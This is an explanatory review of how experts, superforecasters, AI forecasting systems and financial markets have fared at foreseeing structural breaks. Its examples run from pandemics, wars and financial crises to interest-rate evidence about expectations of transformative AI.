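People change their behaviour as an epidemic grows, often before a government tells them to. *Mechanics of pandemics*, a 2026 review, notes that voluntary precautions such as masks helped lower and delay the first COVID-19 peak. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 was far smaller than models had predicted, and *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* attributes the gap to spontaneous changes in behaviour that the models left out. Small changes matter because growth compounds. For example, 1,000 weekly cases become about 2,900 after four weeks if they grow by 30% a week, but about 660 if people become cautious and cases fall by 10% a week.

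A forecast can itself make people cautious. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls this forecast feedback and contrasts it with weather forecasting, where the public's response doesn't change the weather. The philosophy paper *Performative paternalism* points out that an epidemic model can therefore look inaccurate because people acted on its warning.

Such feedback can't easily explain the hubs' worst failures. Forecasts made during growth were usually too low, whereas forecasts that frightened people into staying at home would have turned out too high. Feedback could have contributed to the overshoot after peaks, but people also respond to rising cases and full hospitals, and the hubs' records aren't enough to separate these causes.

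Forecasters can handle the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible policy. This helps a government compare its options, but only the forecast for the policy it adopts can be scored. In May 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked their panel how many daily cases Texas would have in mid-June. The experts' median was 1,358 if the state continued to loosen its restrictions and 825 if it didn't. Texas reopened further, and the first figure was 23% off.

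### From weeks to years

More than 9 million of the American case forecasts were for individual counties, but they all cover the same few national waves, so they amount to far fewer than 9 million independent tests. Their errors show in detail how forecasters handled those waves, but provide much less evidence about how forecasters would handle a different kind of break.

Most hub forecasts also extended only four weeks ahead, and teams could correct them every week. The American expert panel overcame its early bias within about a month. The OBR took nine years to make its largest correction to British productivity growth, partly because each year added little evidence about the trend.

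Waves also reverse, which limits how wrong a forecast of "no change" can be, whereas the error has no such limit after a lasting change in a growth rate. New variants and vaccines did bring lasting changes, and modellers often had to rebuild their models to include them. They could do so within weeks because they already understood how infections spread and soon had data on the new conditions. In April 2020, the British experts had to forecast almost nine months ahead with little data and no chance to revise, and their median forecast of deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5.

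## Expert judgment and forecasting tournaments

Political and social forecasters rarely get the weekly data that helped epidemic modellers correct their mistakes, and may wait years to learn whether they were right about a government or a border. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the first large test of such forecasts in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union collapsed while he was still collecting them.

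### Tetlock's study of experts

During the Cold War, Tetlock heard renowned experts on Soviet policy make confident predictions that contradicted one another. He decided to ask experts for probabilities he could check. Over 20 years he collected 82,361 estimates from 284 people, who had worked in their fields for more than 12 years on average, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Most questions offered three outcomes. In an example from *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, experts divided ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

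The study became famous for the claim that experts predict no better than a chimp throwing darts. The chimp was a figure of speech for random guessing, as *Book Review* (2016) points out. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts did better than chance, but they struggled to beat specialists from other fields and to beat base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

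Beating chance is much easier than beating a base rate. Suppose governments keep their position in 60% of elections, strengthen it in 20% and lose it in 20%. A forecaster who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance has an average Brier score of 0.67 (the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, so lower is better). One who always gives the base rates scores 0.56. An expert who scores 0.60 knows something about politics but would have scored better by using the past frequencies.

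A minority of experts did better than the rest. Tetlock called them foxes, after a fable in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Foxes combined several approaches, while the experts he called hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory.

Almost no mainstream political scientist foresaw the Soviet collapse, and the few who did were often ridiculed. One correct forecast is weak evidence of unusual insight, for them as for the economists who predicted the 2008 crisis. The collapse also changed which questions were worth asking. In 1988 Tetlock asked forecasters which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become declared nuclear powers. Ukraine and Kazakhstan were not on the list because they were still parts of the Soviet Union. After it broke up, both had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and gave them up, which a forecaster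 with a perfect score on the 1988 questions could have failed to foresee.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked some participants for much longer-range forecasts. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each candidate country would declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions in 40 cases. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last answers until 2022. They compared specialists, defined as people who had worked on the topic professionally, with well-educated forecasters from other fields.

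| | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Improvement on always stating the overall frequency of change | 56% | 25% | 24% | 28% |
| Share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Share of forecasts below 50% that were wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

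The second row gives the fairer comparison between topics, because border changes were more common than new nuclear powers and low Brier scores were therefore harder to achieve on the border questions. Non-specialists did about equally well on both topics. Specialists showed roughly twice as much improvement as non-specialists on nuclear weapons, but no more on borders. Errors grew 2.5 times as fast with each extra year on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

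Tetlock and colleagues suggest that political scientists have no principles for predicting when a border will move that are as reliable as the well-understood engineering behind a nuclear bomb. Building a bomb also usually takes years of work that outsiders can partly observe. One participant wrote in 1997 that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring", and both tested weapons the following year. The same forecaster expected North Korea to need another 5 to 10 years, and it tested in 2006.

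Specialists should therefore help most in forecasting breaks that require visible preparation and follow rules they already understand. They may have no advantage if the break depends on a sudden war or the decisions of a few leaders.

However, the evidence is limited. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on three countries, two of which tested within weeks of each other. Of the nine border changes, five involved states that had emerged from the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia and three involved Ethiopia, which means that few of the changes were independent of each other.

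### When the risk itself changes

Nuclear specialists' estimates were also more consistent across periods of different lengths. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who started from 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

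But the formula assumes that the risk stays constant, and a structural break changes it. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first five years and 30% in each of the next four five-year periods. The chance over 25 years is then 78%, so the careful forecaster's estimate of 41% is far too low. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether the best forecasters had adapted to stable conditions and would be more vulnerable than others if events suddenly became more frequent. They describe their own test as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

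Their figures on nuclear war show how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Either way, a single outcome is weak evidence about which group judged the risk better.

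### Social scientists in the pandemic

A more recent study tested forecasts of gradual social trends during an abrupt shock. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of researchers to forecast up to 12 American monthly series, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarization and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received data up to that March and submitted 359 forecasts, each for the next 12 months. The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the public and compared both groups' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a linear trend and a random walk, which extends the series from its last value.

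On average, the social scientists did no better than the public. They were significantly more accurate than the public in four of the 12 series, though the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three statistical methods in one series, which measured how strongly people say they associate careers with men.

Forecast errors normally grow with the horizon, but here they averaged 3.16 in the first six months and 2.59 in the last six, on a scale where 1 is the typical error of a one-month-ahead no-change forecast before the pandemic. Many teams had kept their forecasts close to the last pre-pandemic values. Several series moved sharply away from those values and then started to return later in the year, which reduced the errors. If the changes had lasted, the errors would have stayed large. For much of the data, this was therefore a test of forecasting through a temporary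 shock rather than a structural break.

New data helped more than practice did. In a second tournament that autumn, teams received six more months of data. Teams that entered both tournaments had an average error of 2.54 with their May forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021, and 1.99 with their new forecasts for the same months. Newly recruited teams did as well as those that had updated earlier forecasts. With the extra data, the social scientists beat all three statistical methods in five of the 12 series.

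About half of the teams based their forecasts on intuition or theory alone, without data. In the first tournament, these teams were no more accurate than the public, while teams that used data were more accurate. Teams also did better if they chose simpler statistical models, had a member who had published on the topic, or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Taking the expected course of COVID-19 into account didn't significantly help, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. These traits explain only a small part of the differences between teams, and only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second.

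### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project looked for people with a lasting talent for forecasting, regardless of their credentials. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the project, which won a five-team tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some in probability and put some into groups that could discuss the questions. After each year, they moved roughly the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

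The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average the available estimates and avoid overconfidence. According to Tetlock and colleagues, research on short-range forecasts suggests that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy more than training does, by 25% to 40% compared with about 8% to 12%.

Most of the tournament's questions covered events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One was whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded events that nearly everyone considered impossible. For questions about whether something will change within a few months, the status quo is often the most likely answer.

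Selecting people on such questions could favour forecasters who expect little change. In this invented example, one person always says 10% and another always says 30%:

| Stated probability | Brier score if 10% of the events happen | Brier score if 40% happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.25 |

A tournament held in calm years would select the first person, who would then do worse if events became four times as common. The second person scores better once more than 20% of the events happen. Real superforecasters also separate likely events from unlikely ones and revise their forecasts often, so they might notice the change and recover, as American disease experts did in early 2020. Revising quickly helps less when a question is about the next ten years.

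### Whether superforecasters' skill survives a break

The Good Judgment Project measured forecasters' accuracy over several years of ordinary political events. Its records are strong evidence that skill lasts from one year to the next under those conditions, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would survive a lasting change in them.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders in futures markets swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells their predictions, hardly changed their forecasts, and the Federal Reserve did raise rates again. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presents this as evidence of discipline under stress. But the superforecasters were right because no break happened, and someone who ignored all news would have been right too.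 A fair test would also include cases in which conditions did change, and measure how quickly forecasters noticed.

Other recent evidence covers very short horizons. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' predictions for 16 US Senate races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket, both from the day before the November 2026 election. The superforecasters did slightly better, with an average Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101. Alaska had no result when the company calculated these scores, but the superforecasters would be ahead whichever candidate won there. The lead is still small, and the 16 questions are related.

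A much larger study, covering about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, found that crowds of forecasters are well calibrated overall, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecast horizons ranged from hours to years. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so good average calibration across mostly ordinary questions can hide poor forecasts on the few that matter most.

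### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now perform about as well as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover published series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and often concern one-off events.

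In July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. On market questions it ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

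Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus gives as a typical question how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The organisers then combine the Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. The bots' average score relative to the Pros improved as follows, with 0 meaning a tie:

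| Season | Bots' score relative to Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and the median of all 274 scored −12.08.

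In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes this mainly to speed. An AI system can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question, while people have to rely on judgment because the research would take too long. For one question, Preseen's system read election results that Ethiopia's electoral board had published in Amharic.

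### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that newer AI systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also considers many of the questions unlike those real decision-makers ask. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

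The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and describes the results as closer to parity than to an AI lead. Part of the criticism also doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because people and AI systems there forecast the same questions in the same season. Hatch objects that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. A team of superforecasters might still be ahead, but the Pros' lead over the bots was large in 2025 and had almost disappeared a year later.

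Another objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A high rank on these questions is evidence of accuracy, but weak evidence that a system could notice a break the market had missed.

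Hatch expects AI to forecast very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but considers it untested on geopolitics and new technology. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is more impressed by the systems but writes that researchers still have to learn how the systems' success declines on less traditional questions, such as what would happen under a given policy. AI progress is already an exception to that success, since the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated it.

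AI systems can also inherit the habits of forecasters who succeeded in stable times. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a question about the next three months. Researchers could give the bots questions from before and after a structural break to test whether the advice makes them slow to recognise it.

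## What financial and prediction markets foresaw

Markets have a mixed record of recognising structural breaks, even though traders lose money if they are wrong and can react to news within minutes, while official forecasters often wait months for their next report. The price of a bond or share contains a forecast because the asset is worth only what it will pay its owner later, but prices are harder to read as forecasts than they look.

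### How a price carries a forecast

The simplest prediction-market contract pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30p, people usually read that as a 30% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to gain 10p per contract by buying, and those purchases push the price up.

But people value money more when they are short of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump, and an extra pound is worth twice as much in a slump as in normal times. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays £1 in a slump then trades at about 33p, because the slump accounts for 0.4 (0.2 × 2) of a total value of 1.2 (0.4 + 0.8). The extra 13p is a payment for insurance, so anyone who reads the price as a probability will overestimate the risk.

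Traders can also lack a reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract that pays £1 if an event happens within ten years trades at 5p, and a trader is certain the event won't happen. Betting against it ties up 95p for ten years to earn 5p, a return of about 0.5% a year. A savings account pays more, so the price stays at 5p. Some markets also cap stakes. PredictIt, an American prediction market, for years limited each trader to $850 in any one contract.

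Extreme outcomes cause a different problem. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that money could be worth nothing after human extinction, or in an economy so rich that everyone has all they want. A contract that pays £1 if everyone dies is worthless even to a buyer who is certain that everyone will die.

### Government bonds in July 1914

Investors before the First World War knew that a great war would sharply reduce the value of their bonds. According to Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated in 1899 that such a war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25% to 50%, and few commentators disagreed that bonds would fall steeply. Bond prices should therefore have fallen as soon as investors thought a war more likely, and yields, which move in the opposite direction,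 should have risen.

Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, gives weekly yields for the following month, in percent:

| Government bonds | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
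| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Only Austrian yields moved much before the last week. French yields had also risen slightly, but about half of that rise came before the assassination. On 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, British yields were exactly the same as in June.

The British figures can be used to estimate roughly how much investors raised their odds of war. These bonds paid a fixed sum indefinitely, so a rise in yield from 3.33% to 3.55% means their price fell by about 6%. If investors expected a great war to cut the price by 25%, which was Bloch's lower figure, the 6% fall implies that their estimate of the chance of war had risen by about 25 percentage points four days before Britain entered the war.

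Experts did no better than investors. In the spring of 1914 the journalist Henry Noel Brailsford, a member of an international commission on the recent Balkan wars, wrote that there would be "no more wars among the six great powers". Earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had ended without a war between the great powers, and anyone who sold bonds each time would have lost money. Ferguson concludes that the war was not highly probable beforehand. If so, the calm prices of June were not necessarily a mistake, but investors were still slow to react in late July. In a separate article, Ferguson (2006) considers several long-run changes in the bond market, such as the spread of the gold standard, and finds that none explains why London investors were so slow.

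The market couldn't adapt quickly either, because it closed. Vienna's stock exchange shut on 27 July, and London's shut on 31 July and did not reopen until January 1915. Scattered trades in the street suggest that by the end of 1914 British bonds had lost 9% of their value, French bonds 13% and Austrian bonds 23%. After inflation, an investor who held British government bonds until 1920 lost 46%.

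Investors reacted much earlier to the Second World War than to the First. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, French bonds began to slide in 1935, and Czech bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1938. The Depression, defaults and limits on moving money abroad also affected these prices, so fear of war doesn't explain all of the fall. Ferguson suggests that investors had learned from 1914, but that such lessons fade after about 25 years. Investors may therefore be better at pricing the kinds of break they have lived through.

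### Mortgages, bonds and shares in 2007–08

The earliest market warning of the financial crisis came from the yield curve, which compares long-term with short-term interest rates. Long-term rates are usually higher, but they can fall below short-term rates when traders expect a recession and therefore expect the central bank to cut rates. Yields on ten-year US government bonds fell below three-month yields in the summer of 2006 and mostly stayed there until the following spring. The recession began in December 2007.

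That was a useful warning of a turning point, though it didn't indicate the recession's depth or a coming banking crisis. The signal also isn't reliable. It reappeared in late 2022 and lasted about two years, but no US recession began in 2023 or 2024.

Traders in mortgage securities recognised the trouble next. Banks had divided pools of risky home loans into slices, and the lowest slices took the first losses. An index of low-rated slices lost about a third of its value in the first two months of 2007. The top-rated slices, which banks around the world held as safe assets, traded close to full value until July. Investors saw early that many borrowers would default, but not that the losses would reach the banks.

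Corporate bond investors showed no sign of expecting the financial crisis until the summer of 2007. The credit spread, the extra yield they demand for lending to companies instead of the government, was about 2.5 percentage points for risky American companies that June, close to a record low. By December 2008 it was above 20 points. Shareholders foresaw no more than the New York Fed's staff, who in October 2007 forecast growth of 2.6% for the following year. US share prices reached a record on 9 October 2007.

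Share prices then fell by 57% to their low in March 2009, three months before the recession ended. So investors who had missed the break recognised the recovery early, while most economic data were still getting worse.

### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. US share prices kept rising and reached a record on 19 February. They began to fall sharply only after a large outbreak in Italy, and by 23 March they had fallen 34%. Public health experts had recognised the danger at least three weeks before investors did. But economists surveyed in early February still expected the US economy to grow through the year, and share prices had fallen by about a third before any monthly employment report showed the economic collapse.

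Share prices hit their low on the day the Federal Reserve announced unlimited bond purchases. By August they were at a new record, although more than 8% of American workers were still unemployed. Prices could rise despite high unemployment because a share is a claim on decades of profits. One terrible year removes only a small part of its value, and lower interest rates raise the value of the rest.

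Bond prices give a more direct forecast of inflation. The US government sells ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If a five-year ordinary bond yields 3% and an inflation-linked one yields 1%, the two pay the same if inflation averages 2%. The difference in yields, called breakeven inflation, is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. It is raised by the extra yield investors demand on ordinary bonds for the risk of inflation, and lowered by the extra yield they demand on inflation-linked bonds because those are harder to sell.

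At the end of 2020, five-year breakeven inflation was about 2%, but US consumer prices rose by about 4.5% a year over the next five years. Investors, like the central banks, had missed the break. Breakeven inflation rose to about 3% by November 2021 and about 3.6% in March 2022, when inflation over the previous year was 8.5%. From then until the end of 2025, prices rose by about 3.2% a year. Once the surge was under way, investors judged fairly well how much of it would last, and did far better than someone who assumed inflation would average 8.5%.

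### Brexit and the 2016 US election

Prediction markets missed both big political surprises of 2016. On the eve of Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, betting prices implied a roughly 75% chance that Remain would win, and the figure rose as polling stations closed. Leave won with 51.9% of the vote. Superforecasters had also made Remain the clear favourite, while the final opinion polls were close to even.

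Before the US presidential election that November, betting prices gave Donald Trump a roughly 20% chance of winning. The election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight put his chance at 29%, while the news site HuffPost, using the same polls, put it at 2%. Trump's win gave the market a Brier score of 0.64, FiveThirtyEight 0.50 and HuffPost 0.96.

Two misses are weak evidence that the markets were badly calibrated. If the true chances of the two surprises were 25% and 20% and the votes were independent, both would happen about one time in twenty. People also single out these two votes because the favourites lost.

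Investors had to forecast both the vote and its effects. The pound fell by about 8% against the dollar on the day after the referendum, as most economists had expected it would if Leave won. US stock futures fell by 5% on the night of Trump's victory, but shares were up by 1% by the end of the next day.

### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Prediction markets on AI would have most of these weaknesses, and a bet on transformative AI might take decades to pay out. Some economists have therefore looked at long-term interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first did so in a January 2023 post, when real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low for loans of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

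Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save now, because an extra pound will matter less then. Borrowers must therefore offer savers a higher interest rate. In the standard formula, the real interest rate equals impatience plus a constant times expected growth. The constant measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people get richer.

With impatience of 1% and a constant of 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. With a constant of 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. In the later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish define transformative AI that goes well as growth above 30% a year. If it goes badly and humanity dies out, saving is pointless, so expecting extinction also raises rates. They consider this an advantage of real rates over share prices, which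 extinction would lower and fast growth might raise or lower.

They also tested the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But the 20-year periods overlap heavily, so the data contain few independent cases, and no large economy in them grew at close to 30% a year. The argument therefore extrapolates from ordinary growth to a break far outside the data.

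### How large a chance would show?

The formula assumes that everyone is certain about growth, and uncertainty makes a large difference. This example uses a 30-year bond. Growth is 2%, but there is some chance that a takeoff raises it to 30% for the last ten years. Impatience is 1% and the constant is 1. The bond's price is the probability-weighted average of its value in the two cases, which determines its yield. The last column replaces the takeoff with extinction before the bond pays out.

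| Chance of the event | 30-year real rate with a takeoff (%) | 30-year real rate with extinction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 12.3 | No one lends |

A 10% chance of an unprecedented economic takeoff raises the interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. The effect is small because a bond is almost worthless to its owner after a takeoff, so its price depends almost entirely on its value without one. Savers likewise have reason not to spend everything now, since they will need their pensions if no takeoff happens. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a takeoff nearly certain, but weak evidence against a 10% chance.

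Uncertainty can also push rates down. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution. Expecting a disaster short of extinction could have the same effect. If people expect a depression in which the government still pays its debts, safe bonds become more valuable and their yields fall. Expecting extinction would instead raise yields.

### Who trades and who gains

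A price also depends on who trades and how much money they stake. If most investors have never thought seriously about an AI takeoff, the few who expect one may not have enough money to move the market for government debt. They could still profit before AI arrives. When the yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter, so someone who had bet against the bond would gain as soon as other investors changed their minds. But a trader who bets ten years too early may run out of money or clients before that happens.

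The standard formula treats the population as one person who receives all the growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, transformative AI mainly benefits people who own risky assets. The safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). People who hold safe bonds don't expect to get richer, so they keep saving.

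The same technology can lower interest rates or raise them several times over, depending on who will own it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

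Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. An extra pound loses value quickly if growth means more of the same goods, but people have a reason to save if growth brings new ones, such as a cure for a disease that no money can treat today.

### What yields did when AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether investors react to AI news. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the six weeks before and after a release, US government bond yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

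They then split the releases by how forecasters on Metaculus had responded. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within the same years 5,000 times. After adjusting for the many maturities they tested, the p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if releases had no effect) was 0.007 for a window of 15 trading days on each side and 0.04 for 30 days. A second test, which doesn't assume that release dates are random but uses fewer releases, gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.12. The result held when they left out any single release or controlled for other economic news, but it comes from a small sample over three unusual years.

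The direction is the surprise. Read through the standard formula, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. In a simple version of the model, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves find surprisingly large. They discuss other explanations:

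- As in Maresca's first model above, the gains may go to people who own risky assets rather than to those who hold safe bonds.
- Wealthy people save more of their income, so if AI makes them richer, more money goes into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

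None of these explanations fits the data easily. The first two imply that share prices should have risen around the same releases, but neither the main US share index nor the chipmaker Nvidia's shares moved consistently. If US debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but it barely changed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests.

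The study is fair evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It also weakens the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower long-term rates, a low rate doesn't show that investors expect little from AI.

### Rates and share prices in late 2026

Long-term rates have risen a good deal since the argument first appeared. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He still thinks rates are too low for markets to be expecting 30% growth soon, but concedes that it would be hard to tell from rates whether markets expect 5% growth or today's 2% or 3%.

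By August the real rate was above 3%, while expected inflation held steady at about 2.4%, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). In the calculation above, a rise from 2.75% to 3% corresponds to a chance of takeoff about 8 percentage points higher. But borrowing could explain the entire rise. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links the high real yields to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. A company that borrows to build data centres pushes rates up now, even if its investment later fails.

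The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield, which includes expected inflation, rose from 4.63% in February to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to 5.23% by 25 November (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%*, 2026). Observers explained the rise in different ways, and yields alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed to inflation and company debt. *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) found that, by one measure, expectations of stronger growth mattered most. A JPMorgan Private Bank strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) suggested that investors might be expecting a productivity boom from AI.

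Ten-year breakeven inflation fell from 2.36% to 2.15% in November, during a sell-off in AI shares. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下* (2026) attributes part of the fall to worries that investment would slow. This fits the idea that spending on data centres had been holding rates up, though oil prices also fell.

Share prices are evidence about profits more than about economic growth. Investors value the largest AI companies in the trillions of dollars, but they could do so without expecting a transformed economy. Suppose they want a return of 8% a year and expect a company's profits to grow by 4% a year indefinitely. A value of $1.5 trillion then requires profits of $60 billion in the coming year, because $60 billion divided by the 4% difference between the two rates is $1.5 trillion. Those profits equal about 0.2% of US output, and a company could earn them in an economy that keeps growing at 2%.

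## Forecasts of technological change

Technology forecasters, unlike political forecasters and bond traders, often have decades of data on a quantity that keeps moving in one direction. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013. Extending such a trend is a strong baseline, and energy experts' forecasts have often been less accurate. But trends do speed up, stall or jump, and the tests of extrapolation contain few large changes of this kind.

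### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law was originally the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters also use the name for the broader rule that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

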